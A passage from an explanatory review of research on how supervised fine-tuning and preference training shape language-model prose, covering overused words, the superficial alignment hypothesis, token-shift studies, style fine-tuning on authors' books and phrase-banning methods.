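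Pretraining data is an unlikely source for most of these words. They were far rarer in Wikipedia, news, and physics and mathematics preprints than in abstracts written by GPT-3.5. These collections are stand-ins, since OpenAI has not published its training data. Still, a model that matched the word frequencies in its training data would write this way only if that data were very unusual.

A popular theory is that "delve" is more common in some varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, and that models picked it up from feedback workers who speak them. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts from around the world and found no variety in which the word was unusually common. The test is weak, because most varieties in the collection have only about a million words. If "delve" were as frequent as it was in biomedical abstracts from 2020, only about half of samples that size would contain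 it.

They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts, using a score that is lower for more predictable text:

| | Human abstracts | GPT-3.5 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.05 | 0.89 |

The base model predicted both sets about equally well, while the chat model did better on the machine-written set. Meta's post-training had therefore moved Llama 2 towards the style of another company's chatbot. However, the score reflects every feature of the text, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference. Llama 2 Chat was also trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the test can't separate their effects.

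Juzek and Ward suspected that human feedback caused the overuse, so they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the first sentence, they preferred the other abstract. The word was already notorious, so their choices may not reflect what raters liked when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also had to add the words to abstracts where they didn't always fit. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out feedback as the cause.

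### A habit measured after each stage

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, separated SFT from preference training. They studied a Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English equivalent is a well-known mark of chatbot prose. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in the output of five commercial models as in a set of human texts. They classified 307 uses and judged just over half to be correct but unnecessary, usually because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already dealt with it.

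They then gave the same 1,061 prompts to public checkpoints from five model families and measured the change at each stage, in uses per 10,000 characters:

| | Base model to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

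The first column shows the change from SFT alone, which is positive in every case. In both model families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more than SFT did, and in Tülu 3 it added about eight times as much.

The changes are small, though, and some depend on which answers are counted. If Peng and colleagues leave out answers that hit the length limit, OLMo 2's increase during SFT becomes a decrease. Much of MiMo's density comes from a few very repetitive answers. Most of the open checkpoints also used the construction less than people did, so the table shows it becoming more common, but not the overuse found in commercial models.

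Preference training could plausibly strengthen the habit of writing "not X, but Y". Three of the five reward models that Peng and colleagues tested usually scored this construction above the same content reordered as "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth showed a weaker preference for it, and the fifth leaned the other way. Public preference data provides less support, since the construction appeared in only 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones among about 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's data. After adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text, Peng and colleagues found no clear association between the construction and being preferred in either Tülu 3's data or OLMo 2's.

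### The missing measurement of promotional tone

An upbeat voice might also show up in the opinions a model expresses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had models answer social surveys as particular kinds of people, then checked whether the answers were kinder or more socially approved than those of real respondents. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models showed more of this bias than their base versions at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and slightly less at 3 billion.

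This suggests that post-training can make a model's answers nicer as well as more polished, but choosing a kind answer on a survey is different from overpraising a town. Across 18 models, the bias was largest for social approval and avoiding harm, while a category for softening emotions showed no clear shift. The Qwen comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of SFT.

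In Biber's scheme, the benchmark's fourth dimension, "overt expression of persuasion", reflects features such as infinitives and modal verbs like "should", which are typical of arguing for a course of action. Promotional sentences can lack both, as "The town boasts a vibrant Friday market" does, so the dimension is not a measure of promotion. The study's closest evidence on tone is a single example, in which GPT-4.5 and the Llama base model continued the same memoir about hope. Llama stayed close to the author's hesitant manner, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

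None of these studies measured promotional tone in a base model, its SFT checkpoint and the finished assistant. The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 would make this fairly easy. A researcher could give each checkpoint the same plain facts about several hundred towns, have it continue a neutral opening, and count the sentences in which an adjective adds praise but no information, as Batalo and colleagues did for grant abstracts. If the base model praised the towns as often as the assistant did, marketing copy in the pretraining data would be the likelier source. If praise increased at the SFT checkpoint, that would suggest SFT contributed to it, and the researcher could then check the developers' published demonstrations.

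## How much of the model does fine-tuning change?

If SFT makes a model more promotional, how hard this is to undo depends partly on how much of the model SFT changes. If SFT mostly teaches a manner of answering, a modest set of neutral demonstrations should be enough to teach a different one. If it also changes what the model knows or how it reasons, teaching a new tone could take much more effort and have side effects.

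Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a page as a forum argument, a press release or an encyclopedia article. According to the hypothesis, alignment mainly makes one such style the default, so a small number of demonstrations should be enough.

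### A thousand demonstrations

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. For example, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person. In their own answers they aimed for a uniform tone, and often acknowledged the question before answering it. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning, so it shows what SFT can do alone.

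Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Bard's on 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. Those assistants are long out of date, but the result was striking at the time because 1,000 demonstrations had brought a model this close to commercial products.

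The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative, because Alpaca started from the same base model and used 52,000 demonstrations. The workers still tended to prefer LIMA. Alpaca's demonstrations differed in quality as well as number, so the result doesn't show that the number is unimportant. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind helped little. ChatGPT did the scoring and may have favored the style that the filter selected.

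The human ratings have a similar weakness, because a worker comparing two answers sees their tone, length and layout immediately but may not check their facts. LIMA's ratings are good evidence that SFT can teach a style of answering from few examples, but weaker evidence that it teaches nothing else.

### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change in the models' predictions. Their method has three steps:

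1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write an answer, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, give the base model the same question and the same answer so far, and find where the tuned model's token ranks among the base model's predictions.
3. Label the position "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

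Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the tuned model writes "Great question! The capital of France is Paris." With invented ranks, and treating each word as one token, the result might look like this:

| Token | Great | question | ! | The | capital | of | France | is | Paris | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in base model | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
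| Label | shifted | unshifted | marginal | unshifted | unshifted | unshifted | unshifted | unshifted | unshifted | unshifted |

Only "Great" is shifted. The base model already ranked "Paris" first, so the fact came from pretraining.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the details of the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), some start a list ("Here", "1"), and others introduce a warning or refusal ("However", "sorry") or a closing reminder ("Remember").

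Those shares reflect training on human feedback as well as SFT, but Lin and colleagues also tested two models tuned only by SFT, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. The shifted shares in these models were 5–7%, and many of the same words shifted. SFT alone can therefore produce this pattern.

The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and late in an answer the base model could give that choice a probability close to 1. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest fluently. To get an assistant's style from base models, Lin and colleagues also gave them a prompt with standing instructions and three examples in that style. In their evaluation on 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt could match or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama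 2 70B Chat.

At every position, the base model reads what the tuned model has already written, so the method doesn't show that tuning leaves about nine-tenths of an answer unchanged. In the example, the base model predicts "question" only because "Great" comes before it. On its own, it might have followed the user's question with another question. If the two models' first choices differ at 22% of positions, and those positions fall at random, the first difference will come by about the fourth or fifth token, and after that the models are writing different texts.

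Ranks also don't measure changes in probability. In the earlier worked example, one step of SFT made a plain adjective more likely than "vibrant". The tuned model would write the plain adjective, but the position would count as marginal because the base model ranked that word second. A model could therefore stop calling towns "vibrant" altogether without producing any shifted tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

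In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Both methods used reasoning problems built from programming puzzles, and SFT also used other mathematical problems.

| | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
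|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

A smaller shift under GRPO is expected because it trains a model on its own answers, which consist largely of tokens the model was already likely to produce. SFT demonstrations come from elsewhere and contain many words the model would not have produced. But the two runs differed in other ways. SFT used about 114,000 examples and a learning rate five times as high, while GRPO used about 10,000 prompts and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The starting models had also been through post-training, so the figures don't measure what SFT does to a base model.

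Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT taught the surface style of the data while GRPO adjusted the reasoning. They cite the words that shifted, including "requested" and "allowed" after SFT and "count" and "sum" after GRPO. The division is loose, because the SFT list also includes "algorithm" and "sequence".

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Sparse but Critical*, starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5 32B. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of ranks. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so it detects changes even when the order of the tokens stays the same. On competition mathematics, one reinforcement learning method left more than 83% of positions almost unchanged, and another left more than 98%. SFT on 42,000 reasoning examples distilled from DeepSeek R1 changed a much larger share. The changes were greatest near the start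 of the answer but continued throughout, so the fading that Lin and colleagues saw may be particular to chat, where an answer soon settles into a format that the base model can continue.

Meng and colleagues also compared the models' weights after training with the same number of examples and steps. SFT changed the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and those of a 7-billion-parameter model about seven times as much. Even so, SFT changed the larger model's weights by only about 0.7% of their total size.

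The share of tokens that training changes is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behavior. When Meng and colleagues let the base model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with choices from the model trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers, accuracy fell back to the base level. They tested only reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

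### Gains beyond format

Chat ratings are a poor test of whether SFT improves abilities, so Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable results. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on up to 10,000 demonstrations of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. They used only SFT. Accuracy kept rising with the number of demonstrations, D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, a developer would need 16 times as many demonstrations to double the accuracy. (The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

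They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers to mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 demonstrations, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The hypothesis therefore describes format fairly well, but SFT can still improve accuracy considerably after 100 or even 1,000 demonstrations.

Their most revealing test used LIMA's own data. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and others on 1,000 demonstrations of a specific task, then asked GPT-4o which answers it preferred:

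| Training data | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: preferred | Multi-step questions: correct | Multi-step questions: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Task demonstrations | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other, possibly because training on LIMA produces fuller, chattier answers. This didn't happen with multi-step questions, but a judge's preference still can't be relied on to show what a model knows.

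These results don't settle whether SFT taught the models to reason or made it easier for them to use an ability they already had. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to separate the two by retraining only a model's last step, the linear calculation that turns its internal state into a score for each token. They counted any performance this achieved as superficial since, they argued, the rest of the model must already have contained what it needed. Retraining the last step was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, so they concluded that alignment for those tasks involves more than that step.

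### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict superficial change to the last step. They blame the dispute on vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, the complexity is

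C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of demonstrations with the code to train on them, or a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The pretrained model and standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length. In these terms, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

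Some of the programs they found are tiny:

| Model and task | Result | Program size |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | translation score (BLEU) rises from 22.6 to 34.4 | 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% correct | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, explicit instructions (IFEval) | best score reached | just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

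The two rows for mathematics help to reconcile the two sides. The first 545 bytes produced most of the improvement, and a program nearly 280 times as long added only six points. A little information can therefore be enough for a good score, but the best possible score may need far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found with demonstrations.

Some of the programs are long. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's weights. All these sizes are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

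Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained and post-trained versions. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training may therefore make an existing ability easier to reach. However, the developers of both models had included training data for these tasks in post-training, which could partly explain the difference. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, not supervised fine-tuning alone.

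No one has measured the complexity of a neutral tone, but a prompt counts as a program, and "Use neutral language" is 20 characters long, or 160 bits, not counting the code to run it. If that instruction works on a given model, it takes very little information to get a neutral tone from that model.

### Where the change appears

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined which of them SFT changes. It compared base models with SFT checkpoints for Mistral 7B and for OLMo 2 at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the results isolate the effect of SFT. One measure, centered kernel alignment, equals 1 when two models arrange the same texts in the same way internally. Between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 32B, it stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about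 0.94 at the last layer.

The layers that differ most after fine-tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train, because small changes in the middle of a model can have large effects in later layers. Training only the last layers may therefore not be the best way to change a model's manner. In a test on OLMo 2 1B, adapters in the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 19% for adapters in every layer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters in the second fifth, counting from the input, did best at 37.5%, compared with 28% for every layer.

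Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base models and SFT checkpoints. In OLMo 2 13B, the reported swaps changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.001 to 0.003, which is too little to conclude which layers store what the model learns in SFT. They measured accuracy rather than tone, and style may behave differently. Anand and colleagues, for example, removed much of the AI style from several models through a single direction in their activations.

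### How one demonstration affects other prompts

A set of 1,000 demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of what users will ask, so SFT depends on each demonstration changing the model's answers to other prompts. Ren breaks this influence into three parts. After one small training step on a demonstration u, the change in the model's prediction for another prompt o is approximately

change at o ≈ − learning rate × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

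G is the gap between the model's prediction and the demonstrated token, which is the gradient on the logits described earlier. K measures the similarity of the two examples by how much changing the model's parameters to fit one also changes its prediction for the other. A adjusts for the probabilities the model already gives at o.

Suppose a demonstration uses a plain adjective where the model gave "vibrant" a probability of 0.50, so the gap for "vibrant" is 0.50. Let the similarity be 0.6 for a prompt about another town and 0.05 for one about a soup recipe. Leaving out A and the learning rate, the step pushes "vibrant" down by 0.30 in the other town's description and by 0.025 in the recipe. (In a real model, K is a table of numbers that changes during training.)

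This may explain why manner spreads more easily than facts. If 1,000 demonstrations all describe things plainly, each makes the model less likely to use "vibrant", and these effects add up. Only one of them names a particular town's river, so the others don't reinforce that fact. LIMA's varied prompts and uniform answers suit this mechanism well. But the mechanism also spreads habits that nobody intended to teach. If most of the plain descriptions end with a reminder to check opening hours, the model may start adding reminders to its other answers too.

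### Changing layout and tone

Layout should be among the easiest things to change, because it depends largely on the first few words of a response. If a response begins with "Here are some" or "1.", even the base model will probably continue with a list. Training on demonstrations that begin with an ordinary sentence therefore needs to change only a few predictions to change the layout of the whole answer. Raghavendra and colleagues' formatting results suggest that about 100 consistent examples may be enough to teach a fixed format for one task, although an assistant has to choose a layout for many kinds of request.

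A promotional tone can appear in any adjective or closing clause, so demonstrations meant to remove it have to change the model's predictions throughout the answer and across many subjects. Each change may be small, since the base model often has a plain word among its top few choices. A modest number of demonstrations could therefore be enough if they cover the subjects that attract praise. However, neutral demonstrations about towns might do little to change descriptions of software or job applicants if the model treats those prompts as very different.

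Learning a plainer style does not give a model facts it lacks. A model can learn to write "The town has a market" instead of "The town boasts a vibrant market" without learning when the market was founded or what it sells.

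## Can demonstrations remove promotional and clichéd prose?

Demonstrations can remove much of the promotional and clichéd prose from a model's fiction. In one large experiment, expert readers mostly rejected an assistant's prose, but after the model had further SFT on a single author's books, they chose its prose slightly more often than that of trained writers. There is much less evidence on plain factual prose.

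### Training on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writing by 28 writers from leading US creative writing programs with writing by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models were asked to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write.

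The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. The description became the prompt and the author's own text became the answer. Nobody had to write new demonstrations, and the machine-written text appeared only in the prompts, which SFT usually doesn't train the model to produce. Each model's training data excluded the passage the model would later have to imitate.

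The 28 writers then served as expert readers, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels and chose the better written. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. These are the shares of choices that went to GPT-4o:

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
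|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 19% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 32% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 62% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 53% | 80% |

The prompted excerpts cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30, but that difference is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for experts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. For experts judging quality, it rose from 0.13 for the three prompted assistants together to 1.87 for fine-tuned GPT-4o. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, those odds are about 1.4 and 0.7, so a ratio near 1.9 means a fairly modest preference. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.87 estimate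 is 1.16 to 3.02. It accounts for each reader making several judgments, but not for there being only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author.

Fine-tuning also made the style harder for AI detectors to recognize. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%). GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

To measure clichés, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list candidate phrases in each excerpt. Two researchers checked the lists separately and counted only the phrases they both accepted. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to those phrases. Among prompted excerpts, experts tended to reject those with high Pangram scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

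Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the artificial style instead of just hiding it. They may be right, but the fall from 16.4% to 1.3% is weak support, because when Pangram gives nearly every excerpt a low score, there is little link between its scores and experts' preferences left for clichés to explain. Comparing the cliché densities of the two sets of excerpts would be a more direct test. Even before fine-tuning, clichés explained only about a sixth of the link, so most of what experts disliked in the detectable excerpts was something else.

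The excerpts are better evidence. In one scene from Han Kang's *The White Book*, a woman boils water to sterilize scissors before giving birth alone. When prompted, GPT-4o wrote of "steam curling upward like the last prayers of the desperate". The fine-tuned model wrote that she "filled the biggest rice bowl with water". Its excerpt also has a simile, describing a newborn "as thin as a rat", but it isn't a stock one.

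The training sets ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens, and the larger ones did not reliably produce better imitations. This doesn't show that a few dozen pages are enough, because even an author with only two books, such as Tony Tulathimutte, would supply a few hundred excerpts. The imitation of Tulathimutte was also the clearest failure on style, with readers preferring it only 18% of the time. The median cost per author was $81, including generating 100,000 words.

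Some of the improvement may not come from SFT. The fine-tuned models sometimes made grammatical mistakes or contradicted themselves, so the researchers had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions before anyone read the excerpts. At least one human excerpt went to readers with a misspelling ("fanatasizing"). The corrections could have improved the quality of the AI excerpts. They are less likely to have removed clichés, since GPT-4o had produced the clichés to begin with.

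GPT-4o was also a finished assistant before this training, so the experiment shows that a further round of SFT can override a post-trained model's style, but we can't infer from it what the original SFT contributed to that style. The test prompts had the same form as the training prompts, so the researchers didn't test whether the change carried over to other requests.

A literary voice is also very different from neutral exposition. A model trained on Tulathimutte's writing produced the phrase "a schizo runway reel of potential future selves", which expert readers liked but which would not suit an encyclopedia. The training replaced one strong style with another, and it is unclear whether teaching a model a deliberately unremarkable style would be easier or harder.

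### What readers objected to

The experts had to explain their choices, and their reasons were more specific than a count of clichés. Three experts compared a human imitation of Tulathimutte with one by prompted GPT-4o, and all three preferred the human one. Two objected to the same simile in GPT-4o's version, in which weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and to an ending that explained what the paragraph had already made clear. When three experts compared the same human excerpt with the fine-tuned model's version, all three preferred the model's.

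In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analyzed these explanations along with those of 131 lay readers. Lay readers tended to reward text that flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, particular images and overexplaining. The lay readers chose the prompted assistants' writing for quality in 56% of pairs. If a developer relied on readers like these to compare answers, preference training could preserve the habits that experts want removed.

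The researchers also interviewed 21 of the 28 writers after telling them which excerpts were AI-generated. One was "pretty horrified" because they had expected to be able to tell the difference. Another worried about having picked "the easier as opposed to the more unique" writing. A third conceded that, line by line, the model was "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny". Before the interviews, each writer had received 15 pairs in which a judge had chosen the AI excerpt, so they weren't reacting to a typical sample. Their reactions still suggest that the experts had judged the prose on its merits, since several had been confident they could recognize AI writing and had chosen it anyway.

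### Prompting, and smaller sets of demonstrations

The prompts in the author experiment were long and careful, with 20 excerpts each, and still did much worse than fine-tuning with expert readers. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, found a similar gap for a more ordinary goal, which was to make a voice assistant sound conversational. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages, then rephrase the answers until they were simple enough. They fine-tuned three small assistants on the results and measured how many of each model's answers counted as conversational:

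| | Prompt only | 100 demonstrations | 9,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 23–95%, depending on settings | 46–98%, depending on settings |

For the two OpenAI models, 100 demonstrations produced nearly the whole effect. With the same number, Llama passed 90% in only three of the 18 settings tested, so a small dataset can fail just because the learning rate is wrong.

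The comparison is generous to fine-tuning. The prompt described the tone but included no examples, and the sponsor, Restack, sells software for deploying models. The measure of tone is also crude. It is the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60, and the training answers all scored at least 75. The experiment shows that SFT can very reliably make answers simpler, but a model could pass the test while praising every town it described, since "The town boasts a vibrant Friday market" scores 79. Marquardt and Brule also checked that the answers stayed close in meaning to the expected ones, but their similarity score could easily miss a wrong date or a small loss of accuracy.

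*Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations from a user. It starts with ordinary SFT on them. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and preference training treats each demonstration as better than the model's answers. The process repeats with new answers as the model improves. In tests on emails, news articles and blog posts, and with 16 users, DITTO's win rate was on average 19 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives, which included SFT alone and prompts with examples. A few demonstrations seem to be more effective when the model is also trained to prefer them to its own answers.

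### Phrases that no demonstration contains

SFT never penalizes a stock phrase directly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out the loss, which covers only the demonstrated answers. A phrase such as "stands as a testament to" therefore becomes less likely only as training makes other words more likely at the points where it could start.

That indirect effect can still leave many stock phrases in place. Neutral demonstrations rarely contain the words "stands as a", so training does little to change what the model predicts after them. If the model does write those words, "testament" may be almost as likely to follow as before. Even a low rate of stock phrases per sentence adds up over a long text. Suppose a model starts a stock phrase in 10% of its sentences and SFT reduces this to 2%. If sentences are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence article contains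 at least one stock phrase falls from 88% to 33%.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed a way to penalize such phrases directly. They first generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with a model and looked for words and phrases that it used far more often than people do. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. These words and phrases form a ban list, which can be enforced in two ways.

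One method is to block phrases on a banned list while the model writes. When one appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again. This removed every listed phrase without lowering the writing scores, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

The other is to train the model, using a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". The loss has three parts:

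- The first pushes the raw score of each preferred token above that of the rejected one. It switches off once the gap reaches a set margin, which is 2 by default and makes the preferred token about seven times as likely as the rejected one.
- The second limits how far the scores of these tokens can move from their original values.
- The third holds the scores of all other tokens close to where they started.

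Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO, using the same pairs:

| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO needed the margin to preserve writing quality. In a separate run without it, FTPO removed 98% of the banned phrases, but writing quality fell to 20. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer, which reduced the banned phrases by 66%.

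These results show that a model can lose thousands of stock phrases without getting noticeably worse at writing stories. But GPT-5, rather than human readers, scored the writing quality, and the researchers did not test SFT on the same task, so the results don't show how much better FTPO is than plain demonstrations. As with any word list, a model can also still exaggerate in words that aren't on it.

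### One paragraph, rewritten

Take an invented town and a typical promotional paragraph:

> Nestled in the picturesque Arlen Valley, Harwick is a vibrant town of 4,200 people that boasts a rich cultural heritage. Its beloved Friday market, founded in 1887, stands as a testament to the community's enduring spirit. The historic stone bridge, the oldest in the county, continues to captivate visitors from around the world.

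A plain version might be:

> Harwick is a town of 4,200 people in the Arlen Valley. It has held a Friday market since 1887. Its stone bridge is the oldest in the county.

A developer could use thousands of such pairs in at least three ways. If the promotional paragraph is the prompt and the plain one is the answer, the model learns to tone down text when asked, but it may still write promotional text from scratch. If the prompt is "Describe Harwick" with a list of facts, and the plain version is the answer, the model learns to write plainly from scratch. In preference training, the plain version would be the preferred answer and the promotional one the rejected answer, so the training would directly discourage promotional prose.

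We would like the model to learn to leave out praise that adds no facts. But the two versions also differ in other ways, and nothing in the loss identifies the difference that matters:

| How the plain versions differ | What the model might learn | Demonstrations that would help |
|---|---|---|
| They are about half as long (28 words against 53) | To give short answers to everything | Plain answers that use the saved space for more facts |
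| They have fewer adjectives (one against eight) | To drop useful ones, so that "a rare side effect" becomes "a side effect" | Answers in which adjectives carry information |
| They contain no praise | To leave out a prize or a good review | Answers that name the prize and who awarded it |
| They always change the original | To rewrite text that was already plain | Plain passages that stay as they are |

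Length is especially easy to learn by accident because the token that ends the reply is part of the answer the model is trained on. Every short demonstration makes the model more likely to stop early.

The plain version above also contains a mistake. The original gives only the year the market was founded, but the rewrite adds that the town has held it ever since. The market could have closed for 30 years. A model trained on many rewrites like this could learn to make small, confident changes to the facts.

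Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, shows how far such side effects can go. Two Llama models rewrote human passages in a formal style, and Paneru trained other models on 25,140 of the resulting pairs to turn the rewrites back into the originals. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, and another was BART-large, an older model with 406 million parameters:

| Average per passage | Formal rewrite (input) | Human original (target) | Mistral 7B | BART-large |
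|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 50.8 | 77.9 | 46.3 |
| Contractions | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Commas | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

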